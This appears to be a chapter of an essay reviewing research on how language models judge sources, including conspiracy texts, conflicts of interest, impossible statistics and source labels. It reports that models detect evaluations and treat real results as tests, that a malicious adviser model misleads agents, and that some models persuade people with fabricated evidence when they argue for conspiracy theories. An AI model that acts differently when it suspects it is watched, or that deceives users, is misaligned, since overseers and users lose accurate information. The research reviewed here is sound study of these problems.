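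This account comes from one amused user's summary of one conversation, but others reported similar behavior. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, found that Gemini 3's reasoning treated her factual articles as fiction, partly because they mentioned GPT-5, which it treated as imaginary. The system prompt gave the correct date, but the model treated that as part of the fiction too. Another user reported that the model still treated the date as doubtful after searching.

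*Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes the same habit in February 2026, with search switched on. Asked who led the Department of War, the model gave the right name, but its reasoning said that the dates in the search results suggested "alternate reality or satire". When another question involved news about the vice president, it concluded that the results were "almost certainly simulated" and that someone was testing it. The suspicion had spread from the user to the search engine and the news sites, much as Keeley describes. The model still nearly always gave a reasonable answer, because it chose to answer as though the results were real. That kept users from being misled, though the model wasted a lot of computation.

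Nobody outside Google knows why the model behaves this way. Blair suspects that its training included so many tests that it came to expect one everywhere. A reader of the later post wonders whether Google was trying to make it resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text to take control of a model. If so, training it to be vigilant made it disbelieving in general.

### When a model suspects a test

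Gemini's suspicion is harder to dismiss because developers constantly test their models, often with invented documents. Governments test models too. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's own pre-release tests, which indicate that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Models that suspect a test are often correct. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, recognised tests of its alignment and often understood exactly what they were for.

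A high rate of suspicion during tests shows that a model can recognise them only if the model is less suspicious the rest of the time. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found that a simple classifier could use each model's internal activity to separate test prompts from real ones. The classifier scored above 0.7 for every model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So the models carry information about whether they are in a test, though a score near 0.7 would leave many errors. Gemini 3, by contrast, gave Blair a probability of between 10% and 65% that an ordinary coding request was an evaluation.

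How often a model is right to suspect a test depends on how common tests are, as well as on how well it can spot them. Suppose a model suspects 95% of tests and 10% of ordinary conversations. Its suspicions would be right about 90% of the time in a laboratory where half of its conversations are tests, but only about 1% of the time in public use if one conversation in a thousand is a test. A model that learned its habits mainly in the laboratory could remain just as suspicious in public use, even though its suspicions would now usually be wrong.

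Suspecting a test is also different from doubting a source. If a user asks about the capsules and the model thinks the question may be a test, the regulator's notice might be invented, but the model should still say what the notice would imply if it were genuine. Telling the user that the notice is fake has no benefit, and if the user is real, it may lead someone to buy useless capsules.

### Whether models recognise conspiratorial reasoning

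An assistant that could recognise the CONSPIR traits might catch some of these mistakes in its sources or its own drafts. Bates and colleagues gave models excerpts from their collection and asked which traits each excerpt showed. They scored the answers with macro-F1, which penalises both missed traits and false alarms and weights rare and common traits equally.

| | Main trait | All traits |
|---|---|---|
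| Always guessing the commonest trait | 17 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, best result | 59 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, best result | 61 | 43 |
| Human annotators | 70 | 62 |

The models came fairly close to people at naming the main trait and did much worse at finding all of them. People found the task hard too, and a second researcher who relabelled a sample agreed only moderately with the official labels. A more serious limitation for an assistant that reads the open web is that every excerpt showed at least one trait, so the scores don't measure how often a model would find conspiratorial thinking in a sound newspaper investigation of a drug company.

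A model that recognises a conspiratorial trait won't necessarily resist it. In a second experiment, the researchers asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3, to rewrite texts so that they sounded more journalistic. The texts were 50 false claims that fact-checkers had already refuted and 50 conspiratorial excerpts on similar topics. The models complied without objection for 19.7% of the refuted claims and 40.3% of the conspiratorial excerpts. GPT-4o refused only 3 of the 50 excerpts. Sometimes a model called a text problematic and then presented its framing as one side of a legitimate debate.

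GPT-4o was more likely to refuse texts that showed evil intent or immunity to evidence than texts with other traits. Bates and colleagues infer that safety training teaches models to spot familiar false claims but not conspiratorial reasoning about less well-known subjects. That is plausible, but rewriting a text isn't the same as believing it. The refuted claims were also easier to refuse, since each was a definite statement on record as false, while an excerpt might only hint at a claim. The researchers also chose the most sensational of several matching excerpts. The experiment gives reason to worry about assistants that summarise pages in their own confident prose, but it didn't test how such assistants judge those pages.

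In *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*, Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2025) found a similar divide between specific theories and general suspicion. They gave four downloadable models 126 statements from scales that psychologists use to measure conspiracy beliefs in people. The models rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral. On average, they gave 3.8 to statements that the truth is hidden from the public and 3.4 to statements that nothing is a coincidence, but only 2.2 to statements about UFOs and aliens. A version of Google's Gemma 3 with its safeguards removed agreed more strongly than the others.

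Agreeing that the truth is hidden isn't necessarily conspiratorial. Governments keep secrets, as tobacco companies did, and people also agree moderately when asked about hidden truths. The models' answers may partly reflect a tendency to agree with any statement, since they also agreed with statements in favour of open-minded thinking. That can't be the whole explanation, because they rejected claims about UFOs. Corso and colleagues speculate that developers train models to reject particular well-known theories and pay less attention to the outlook behind them. The researchers also found that putting a few conspiratorial beliefs into a model's instructions easily shifted its other answers in the same direction.

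### Talking people out of conspiracy beliefs and into them

Argument can weaken conspiracy beliefs, which suggests they aren't completely self-sealing. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues With AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of it in a short conversation. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. The conversations didn't reduce belief in conspiracies that had really happened.

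A drop of 20% leaves most people still believing, so some of them may be immune to evidence, but the average believer clearly wasn't. Many may have seemed immune because nobody had answered their particular reasons before, which takes a human debunker a lot of time. Later experiments found that the conversations worked because of the facts and evidence in them.

In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied what a model can do when hardly any facts are known yet. They ran experiments within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All 1,514 participants held conspiratorial views about one of the events. Some talked to a model that tried to change their minds, some read a list of the known facts, and some talked to a model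 about another subject.

In both experiments, debunking lowered people's belief in their own theory by about 7 points more on a 100-point scale than an unrelated conversation did. It also lowered belief by about 6 points more than the list of facts did. In the Trump case, where almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on evidence than in conversations about older theories, and more often asked questions and urged caution. In one conversation it distinguished "the absence of complete transparency" from a deliberate cover-up, a distinction lost in self-sealing reasoning. These conversations lowered belief in a plot without clearly raising trust in the official explanation, which seems right because there was hardly an official explanation to trust.

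The researchers also tested whether the conversations had lasting effects on how people judged later events. When a second gunman appeared at Trump's property two months later, participants who had talked to the debunking model had about half the odds of believing that the truth would be hidden from most people. In the follow-up after Kirk's death, the conversations had no significant effect on beliefs about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. Scores for general conspiracy beliefs were about 3 points lower, a barely significant difference. This is weak evidence that one conversation makes people less conspiratorial in general.

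Models can use the same skills to promote conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were each unsure about a conspiracy theory. A model then argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

| Model | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | Claims that were false, arguing for |
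|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Except for the version told to be accurate, the models were about as good at spreading the theories as at refuting them, but very large changes of mind were more common after debunking. With the unguarded GPT-4o, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

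Participants rated the unguarded model as about equally unbiased whichever side it took, and found it more informative and more collaborative when it promoted the conspiracy. They had chosen theories they already found somewhat credible, so a model that agreed may have been more pleasant to talk to. In one conversation, the standard GPT-4o used fabricated evidence to argue that the government controls behaviour with aircraft trails, raising a participant's confidence in the theory from 49% to 99%.

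Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its success at promoting conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds and left its debunking about as effective as before. In some conversations it argued against the theory it was supposed to defend. When it did defend the theory, it could still persuade people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Claude made half as many false claims as Grok and Gemini but moved people at least as far, so lying doesn't seem to have been what persuaded them.

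Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 argued against the conspiracy in most of the conversations where it was instructed to promote it, and belief in those conversations fell by 14 points. The researchers also tested corrections. After the unguarded GPT-4o had promoted a theory, they told participants that it had misled them, and another copy of the model rebutted its false claims in a second conversation. Participants accepted the correction despite having just learned of the deception, and belief dropped by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started.

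## Whether language models discount interested sources

Researchers who test language models with interested sources have mostly found the models too trusting, although Gemini 3 mistook genuine news for forgeries. When a question states what an adviser stands to gain, many models trust the advice less, much as people do. They do this less reliably when the interest is one detail in a longer text, which is how an assistant would normally encounter it.

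### Advice and overheard answers

Wu and colleagues began by testing whether language models have the basic ability to treat a statement meant to influence them differently from one they merely overhear. They adapted a two-player game in which each player must say how many more blue circles than yellow ones a picture contains. The second player gets a harder picture with the same answer, makes a guess, and then sees a number from the first player before answering again. Sometimes this number is advice, which the first player can falsify, and sometimes it is the first player's actual guess, which the second player has "spied".

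GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played both roles. As the second player, they moved further towards a guess they had spied on than towards advice, and further when the players shared their winnings than when only the better player earned anything. People do the same, though the models reacted more strongly to the difference in rewards.

The models could also be very easy to sway. People moved about 34% of the way towards advice and 37% towards a guess they had spied on. When the models reasoned step by step, they moved more than 60% of the way in three of the four cases. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning may have made the models trust the other player too much. But the models' first guesses were right only 16% to 43% of the time, compared with 55% for people, and the other player had seen an easier picture, so the models had more reason to follow the other player.

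According to the instructions, advice didn't have to be honest and spying always revealed the real guess. The game therefore shows that models can act on a warning about motives, but not that they would consider motives without one.

### Paid recommendations in short scenarios

Wu and colleagues then gave ten language models the credit card, house and prescription scenarios that Oktar and colleagues had used with people, each with 16 combinations of adviser and payment. In separate conversations, each model rated how good the recommended option was, how much each adviser cared about the listener, and how much each payment would mean to the adviser. The researchers put the ratings of advisers and payments into the rational model of advice and compared its predictions with the language model's ratings of the option.

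| Model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .911 | .943 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .876 | .922 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | .845 | .941 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | .788 | .925 |
| o3-mini | .716 | .712 |
| o1 | .705 | .861 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .608 | .701 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | .349 | .550 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | .326 | .643 |
| Gemma 3 4B | .288 | .266 |

The larger models did well, except for the three reasoning models (o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1), which work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1's low average combines very different results on two versions of the task. The correlation was .79 when the scenario cast the model as the person receiving the advice, but −.14 when a user described the same situation and asked for the model's opinion, which is the position an assistant is nearly always in. The correlations for o1 and o3-mini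 were also lower in the second version, but only by about .1.

These figures measure how consistent a model's belief in a recommendation is with its own opinions of the adviser and the payment, not how accurate that belief is. A model that greatly overestimated strangers' honesty, and believed their recommendations accordingly, could still score close to 1. The task also made the interest hard to miss, because each model rated all 16 combinations in one conversation and could see the bonus change from one question to the next. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current reasoning models would do.

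### Sponsored videos

For a more realistic test, Wu and colleagues took 300 random sponsor messages from YouTube videos and removed the brand names. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 how good each product was, how valuable the deal was to the YouTuber, and how much the YouTuber cared about viewers. Correlations with the rational model ranged from −.01 to .19, and most were close to zero.

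The researchers suspect that the extra text distracted the language models. The rational model fitted their responses to the shortest quarter of the messages better than their responses to the longest quarter in ten of twelve comparisons. In one comparison, GPT-4o's correlation was .39 for short messages and zero for long ones.

But a low correlation was likely for another reason too. In the short scenarios, the adviser could be a stranger or a romantic partner, and the bonus could be nothing or $1,000, whereas every YouTuber in the sample had a sponsor. If most of them seem about equally trustworthy and equally well paid, a careful reader's ratings will depend mainly on the product information in the message and will hardly correlate with trust or payment. Wu and colleagues also point out that the models' ratings may have reflected how knowledgeable each YouTuber was, which the rational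 model leaves out. So the near-zero correlations don't show that the models failed to discount the adverts. A better test would compare a model's rating of a sponsored message with its rating of the same praise from someone without a sponsor.

Wu and colleagues also added a steering prompt, a sentence telling the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, "specifically paying attention to their intentions and incentives". The correlation rose in all twelve combinations of model and question format, and the rise was statistically significant in eight, but the correlation never exceeded .31. The researchers calculate the score from intentions and incentives, so part of the gain may come from telling the models what to base their ratings on. Nobody checked whether the new ratings were closer to the products' real quality.

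The prompt's wording seems to matter a lot. The researchers also asked GPT-4o what the speaker was trying to achieve and what the speaker's "likely goals or interests" were, which is nearly the same request. That version raised the correlation in two formats and left it slightly below zero in the other two.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Skepticism*, describe experiments on whether models can infer a teacher's intentions in language lessons. They report more success with a prompt based on a model of teaching, which they say raised the correlation for real lesson material to between .29 and .35. However, all 46 of their comparison figures for other models match Wu and colleagues' figures for credit cards, houses and YouTube adverts to the third decimal place. This could hardly happen by chance if the tasks were different, so the paper isn't independent evidence, however the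 match came about.

### Advice from a hidden opponent

Robinson and colleagues tested six newer models and measured whether they succeeded at a task, not just whether their ratings were consistent. The models were Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. Acting as an agent, each model had to find a safe download among virus-ridden websites, pick the best of four online listings while avoiding a scam, or choose which of four code changes would fix a security hole.

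Another model, GPT-5, sent the agent advice at every step. GPT-5 had the right answer and secret instructions either to help the agent or to mislead it. In one task, the agent had to choose between adverts for a classic car. One advert was for a convertible at half the price of the others. The malicious adviser called it a bargain, while the helpful adviser treated the low price as a reason for caution.

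| Task | No advice | Malicious advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe download (4 tasks) | 79% | 29% | 83% |
| Online listings (10 tasks) | 68% | 22% | 92% |
| Code changes (10 tasks) | 67% | 41% | 98% |
| Average | 71% | 31% | 91% |

Malicious advice cut success by 40.6 percentage points on average. With the listings, agents did slightly worse than the 25% expected from random choice. Claude Opus 4.8 had both the largest and the smallest drop, falling from 75% to zero on downloads but only from 70% to 60% on code. The results for single models are rough, since there were four download tasks and a 75-point drop means failing three more of them. Models that did well without advice were not reliably better at resisting bad advice.

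The researchers also asked the models to rate the recommended action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (ideal). Harmful recommendations averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the agents could tell good advice from bad but didn't use this ability because they trusted the adviser too readily. The averages fit that conclusion, though the ability was uneven. Claude Opus 4.8 rated harmful recommendations only −0.17 on average, and the six models together rated helpful advice about downloads just 0.05.

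Some trust was also reasonable. The agents' instructions described the messages as suggestions from an external adviser and didn't mention that the adviser might have other aims, so the agents had no way of knowing there was an interest to discount. The experiment therefore tests whether agents check advice against the facts they have, not whether they discount advice from a source they know earns a commission.

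Robinson and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that training may have made models naively trusting because developers reward answers that people like. They also cite a 2026 paper by Myra Cheng, Robert Hawkins and Dan Jurafsky, which links a lack of epistemic vigilance to models' failure to challenge harmful beliefs. For example, a user who asks how many capsules can replace their heart medicine assumes that capsules can replace it, and a model that simply answers the question accepts that assumption.

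### Filtering advice before the agent reads it

To protect the agents, Robinson and colleagues built what they call a vigilance harness, a program that controls what the model sees and combines its answers. It queries the model three times in separate conversations:

1. One query extracts the recommended action from the adviser's message.
2. Another rates that action from −1 to 1 without seeing the message. This rating is *v*.
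3. A third chooses an action independently, without seeing the message or the rating.

The harness keeps a running estimate, λ, of how useful the adviser is, starting at 0.5. It treats (1 + *v*) ÷ 2 as the probability of such a rating if the adviser is helpful, and (1 − *v*) ÷ 2 as the probability if the adviser is malicious. Bayes' theorem then gives a new probability, *p*, that the adviser is helpful, and the harness moves λ part of the way towards it:

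new λ = λ + 0.5 × |*v*| × (*p* − λ)

Suppose the adviser recommends the half-price convertible and the model rates that choice −0.6. The two probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, so *p* is 0.2, and λ falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.5) = 0.41. The harness compares this with τ, a fixed estimate of how often the agent succeeds alone. If τ is 0.7, the harness selects the agent's own choice because τ is higher than λ. If the model had rated the recommendation 0.9 instead, λ would be just over 0.70, and the harness would narrowly select the adviser's choice.

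With these settings, λ must stay between 0.25 and 0.75 after one message. An agent with a τ of 0.2 will therefore always follow an adviser's first recommendation, and one with a τ of 0.8 will never follow it unless the agent already agrees. The results fit this. With τ at 0.2, agents failed every listing and code task under malicious advice and solved every one under helpful advice. At 0.8, helpful advice made almost no difference on those tasks.

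They also tested a much simpler protection, which was to warn the agent in its instructions that recommendations could be helpful or manipulative and that it should follow only those it believed were correct.

| | Success with malicious advice | Success with helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice without protection | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Warning prompt | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| Harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |
| No adviser | 71.2% | 71.2% |

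The harness raised scores by 36.4 points when advice was malicious and lowered them by 17.2 when it was helpful. The warning raised them by 18.1 and lowered them by 15.6, so it gave about half the benefit with nearly the same loss. On code, where spotting a bad recommendation takes technical knowledge, the warning raised scores by less than one point.

An agent with the harness does about as well as one with no adviser. On these averages, the agent would do better to take advice without protection if fewer than about 32% of advisers are malicious, and to ignore all advisers if more than about 39% are. The harness is the best of the three policies only between those rates. There were too few tasks to treat that range as exact, but it shows that the harness preserves little of the value of good advice.

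The harness uses the same τ for every decision in a task, so it doesn't allow for the way a person who usually chooses well but has no idea about a particular car would listen more than usual. The harness also depends on the model giving good ratings. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle where models were worse at recognising harmful moves, the warning worked better than the harness. However, the harness records its ratings, so a user can see why the agent rejected a recommendation.

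### Impossible statistics

A source with something to sell can also make its claims look rigorous. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Rohan Pradhan and Steve Goley tested whether models notice when the numbers behind a claim can't be right. Models estimated a figure, such as the percentage of customers a company keeps, after reading a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about it. The researchers varied how one source, usually an analyst, presented a claim.

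In one version, the analyst describes a study of 2,400 accounts and reports that the company keeps 75% of its customers, with a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78%. In another, the interval is 74.97% to 75.03%, which would require a sample of millions. Other versions leave out the statistics, leave out the description of the method, or use technical jargon that doesn't suit the problem.

An index measures the analyst's influence on the model's estimate. It is 0 if the estimate matches the average of the other sources and 1 if it matches the analyst's figure. If the others average 82% and the analyst says 49%, a model estimate of 62% scores about 0.6.

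When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, describing a sound method greatly increased the analyst's influence, and valid statistics increased it further. Impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones, while unsuitable jargon had little effect.

The researchers also showed the models each claim alone and asked them to review it for statistical problems. All six models spotted the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. Five usually spotted an implausibly high correlation in a public health example, but none reliably caught an impossible *p*-value in a marketing example. The models also criticised every valid claim, so they seem to find fault whenever they are asked to.

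The 74% is an average over examples that differ a lot. The impossible interval was the easiest error to see, and there Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 gave the analyst almost exactly the same share of influence as when there were no statistics. Arguably they should have trusted the analyst less, since an invented number casts doubt on the rest of the study. In the marketing example, the models mostly couldn't recognise the error.

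The public health example is better evidence that models fail to account for problems they can detect. When Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the claim alone, it identified the implausible correlation 96% of the time. In the group chat, the analyst had 84% of the total influence on the model's estimate when the claim included that correlation, and 75% when it included a believable one.

Sometimes a model noticed the problem but still relied on the analyst. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called one impossible interval "suspicious" in its reasoning, then decided to give the analyst significant weight. Turning reasoning off barely changed the overall result.

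To look for an explanation, Pradhan and Goley trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two of the models, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1. When a model read a claim alone, a classifier could tell valid numbers from impossible ones. When the claim was part of the group chat, the same approach barely beat chance, although it could still tell a suitable method from an unsuitable one. The information about the numbers may persist in a form these classifiers can't detect, but the result fits the models' behaviour.

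### Conflicts of interest in the same experiment

The design also varied whether sources had a conflict of interest, and *Trust, but Don't Verify* reports the result in an appendix. Disclosing a conflict changed the analyst's influence by an average of only 0.018 on the index, compared with 0.445 for replacing a bare claim with a sound method and valid statistics. In Kesselheim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, doctors were clearly less willing to prescribe a drug when they saw that a company had paid for the trial.

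The experiment suggests that models don't react much to hints of an interest, but it doesn't show that they ignore conflicts of interest, because many of the disclosures were very oblique. One analyst added that it was the "same model I built when I sourced them", which only a reader who knows the investment business would recognise as a conflict. Another said that a disease model had predicted a spring surge before the official figures showed it, which sounds more like a good track record. Only a few disclosures were plain, such as an advertising agency's statement that it had proposed doubling its fee because of its results. A version in which the analyst openly earns a commission would be more informative.

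### Instructions to check the numbers

Pradhan and Goley tried three added instructions. Telling models to think critically about all sources had almost no effect. Telling them to verify that each source's statistics were consistent lowered the influence of impossible statistics in all six models, but also lowered the influence of valid ones. The third instruction was a checklist of the kinds of error in the experiment, which only someone who already knew the errors could write.

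| Model | Impossible statistics, before → with checklist | Valid statistics, before → with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | .67 → .28 | .68 → .50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | .64 → .19 | .72 → .42 |
| GPT-5.4 | .48 → .26 | .58 → .54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .39 → .38 | .40 → .52 |
| Qwen 32B | .24 → .36 | .24 → .48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | .65 → .70 | .71 → .81 |

The researchers describe the outcome as blanket scepticism, meaning that every model that trusted impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less. With the checklist, that was true of Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, but Claude Haiku 4.5 trusted impossible statistics very slightly less and valid ones more. As with lessons for human readers, a general loss of trust can accompany better discrimination. With the checklist, the gap in influence between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models. For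 GPT-5.4 it grew from .10 to .28, while the influence of valid statistics fell by only .04.

The more realistic instruction to verify statistics did much less. It clearly widened the gap only for Claude Opus 4.5, from .01 to .20. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lowered the influence of valid statistics slightly more than that of impossible ones.

### Kinder motives than people see

Whether a model discounts a source sensibly also depends on the motives it attributes to that source. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared five models with two groups of people, 867 in all. On a scale from 1 to 6, the models and the people rated the character and possible motives of a doctor who learned of fraudulent billing and either kept quiet or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper.

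The models mostly agreed with people that a doctor who spoke up had better character than one who stayed silent, but they disagreed with people about why the doctor spoke up.

| Change in rating when the doctor reports the fraud | People | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
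| Wish to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People rated a whistleblower as more dutiful than a silent doctor and somewhat more hostile, but no keener to help others. Every model rated the whistleblower as keener to help. Averaged over all versions of the story, the models also rated self-interest 0.91 points lower than people did. In four of the five models, ratings of the doctor's hostility were less closely linked to low ratings of the doctor's character than they were among people.

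The models' ratings aren't necessarily wrong. The doctor is fictional, so there are no real motives to compare them with, and people tend to overestimate how much self-interest drives others. Wu and Dreher also had the models answer as simulated survey participants, which may differ from how they would judge a source for a user. The difference between models and people could still matter if a former employee accused the capsule maker of hiding a failed trial. A model that attributed the accusation only to public spirit might not check whether the accuser had since joined a rival company, and a person who suspected a grudge might dismiss the accusation even if the trial records would confirm it.

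## How labels and developer instructions change models' trust

Labels and developer instructions can also change a model's trust in a claim without giving it new evidence about the claim. A label may name the author, outlet or tools behind a text, and a developer may use the system prompt to tell the model which sources to doubt. Either can help the model take a source's record into account. But a label can also trigger a stereotype, and an instruction can carry the developer's prejudices into every conversation.

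### The same statement from different authors

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models to state the right position on 24 topics, such as mask-wearing in a pandemic and the war in Ukraine. OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 2, the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner and the French model Mistral together wrote 4,800 short statements. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten descriptions of the author, for 192,000 ratings in total. One description was blank, and the others included "a person", a person from China, France or the United States, and various language models.

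When the researchers named no author, the models' average agreement was above 90%. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek's fell the most, by 6.2 percentage points overall and by 24.4 points on three international political topics (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza). On those topics, Grok 2's agreement fell by 14.2 points and o3-mini's by 2.6, while Mistral's drop of 4.5 points wasn't statistically significant.

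Changing the author label reduced some individual ratings to 0%. DeepSeek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was labelled "a person" and 0% when the author was labelled Chinese, on the grounds that a Chinese person would support the One-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public health care fell from 95% to 0% when the author was labelled American. But the Chinese label made no visible difference on environmental topics, and on Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with Chinese authors and slightly less with American ones.

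Germani and Spitale suggest that the models expect people to share their government's views and give lower ratings to statements that don't fit. But a poor fit is a reason to take a statement more seriously. A Chinese author who supports Taiwan's independence, like a seller who admits that a product doesn't work, has little to gain by saying so and may be taking a risk.

The result may partly reflect a misunderstanding. The prompt asked how much the model agreed with the statements, but DeepSeek's explanations read as if it had been deciding whether a Chinese person would say such a thing. The statements were also opinions about policy, where the author's identity should hardly matter. Still, an assistant that used ratings like these to choose which comments to pass on would tend to leave out Chinese dissidents.

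### Testimonial injustice

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker (not the Elizabeth Fricker who wants hearers to watch for signs of untrustworthiness) calls this kind of wrong testimonial injustice. It happens when prejudice about a speaker's social identity leads a hearer to give the speaker too little credibility. Her best-known example is Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a black man whom a white jury in Alabama disbelieves despite strong evidence that he is innocent. The jury reaches a false verdict and also wrongs Robinson as someone who knows what happened.

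Fricker considers it an innocent error, not an injustice, when a hearer doubts a speaker because of a generally sound rule and the speaker turns out to be an exception. For example, someone who doubts a salesman's praise of his own car may misjudge an honest salesman without being prejudiced against him.

For Fricker, a prejudice resists contrary evidence because its holder has an emotional stake in it. A language model probably has no such stake, so DeepSeek may not be prejudiced in her sense, but the speaker still loses credibility. A model may also apply the same stereotype in millions of conversations, and so affect far more speakers than a prejudiced juror could.

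### Institutions and mastheads

Other kinds of identity seem to matter less to models than nationality did in that experiment. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 downloadable models pairs of tables that disagreed about a fictional person, building or event. Each model chose an answer, once without sources and once with an invented source attached to each table. The researchers measured how much the sources changed the probability of an answer. If a model gives an answer a probability of 0.50 without sources, and 0.70 when a government agency supports it and a social media user supports the alternative, its preference for the agency is 0.20.

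Across 7,440 pairs of tables, the models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. An individual's age, sex and academic title had only weak effects, and most models slightly favoured women and older people.

Much of this is sensible, since the agencies had names like "Civil Registry", and a civil registry ought to have a record of when a resident was born. But the invented sources had no obvious stake in the answers, so the experiment can't show whether a model would also believe a ministry about its own failures.

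The preferences were also easy to overturn. When Schuster and colleagues repeated the claim from the less credible source, the models could switch to it, even though repeating a claim adds no evidence. Extra training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences between sources.

Real newspapers have track records that invented ones lack. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) studied vision-language models, which can read images as well as text. They made screenshots of six dull news articles, changing only the newspaper's name at the top. They asked the model whether this was "a credible, trustworthy news source" and measured how strongly it favored "yes" over "no".

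| Name on the page | Log-odds of "yes" | Probability of "yes" over "no" |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | +6.32 | 99.8% |
| BBC | +3.91 | 98% |
| *Daily Mail* | +1.48 | 81% |
| *Daily Mirror* | +1.06 | 74% |
| *The Sun* | −0.66 | 34% |
| *National Enquirer* | −4.59 | 1% |

These figures are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model the researchers examined most closely. Its ranking of eight outlets correlated at 0.88 with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that grades outlets for accuracy. With only eight outlets, the true correlation could be much lower (the confidence interval starts at 0.26). The model also made at least one clear mistake, ranking the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror* when the site does the opposite.

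Liao and Cao also wrote well-sourced and badly sourced versions of the same story. The outlet's name affected the model's answer about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the sourcing did. They describe this as the brand overriding the evidence, but they asked the model about the news source, and the name is highly relevant to that. Asking whether the story was true would have been a better test.

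### Papers that disclose help from AI

Labels can also describe how someone produced a text. Authors who submit papers to ICLR, a machine learning conference, now have to state how they used AI. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) replaced only this statement in 150 real submissions. Six AI reviewers then rated up to nine versions of each paper from 0 to 10, producing 23,652 reviews.

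Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research feedback made no significant difference to ratings. Disclosing that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments and drafted the paper, with the authors checking each step, significantly lowered the ratings from three of the six reviewers. Google's Gemini 4 Argon took off 0.48 points when it gave only a rating and 0.32 when it wrote a review first. Disclosing that AI had done everything lowered the ratings from all six. In that case, Gemini 3.8 Flash took off 4.12 points when it gave only a rating but 0.51 when it wrote a review first. Writing the review seems to have made this model rely less on the label.

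Even the smaller penalties could matter to authors. The researchers simulated a conference where a single AI reviewer picks the best 27.4% of papers and only one author discloses using an agent. In the cases with a significant rating penalty, that author's chance of losing an accepted place was usually 8 to 18 percentage points higher than after an ordinary second review. A reviewer like this gives honest authors a reason to disclose less, as did the doctors who marked down company-funded trials.

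A reader could reasonably suspect that agents make more mistakes in experiments than people do. Leysen and colleagues reply that this suspicion should lead a reviewer to examine the data and code, whereas their AI reviewers lowered the rating without checking either. Their reply seems right, but it fits poorly with their suggestion that conferences consider hiding the statement from AI reviewers, because a reviewer who never sees the statement can't use it to decide which papers need a closer look. They disclose that Claude helped design their own experiments, wrote the code and drafted the text.

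### When an outlet's name is fair evidence

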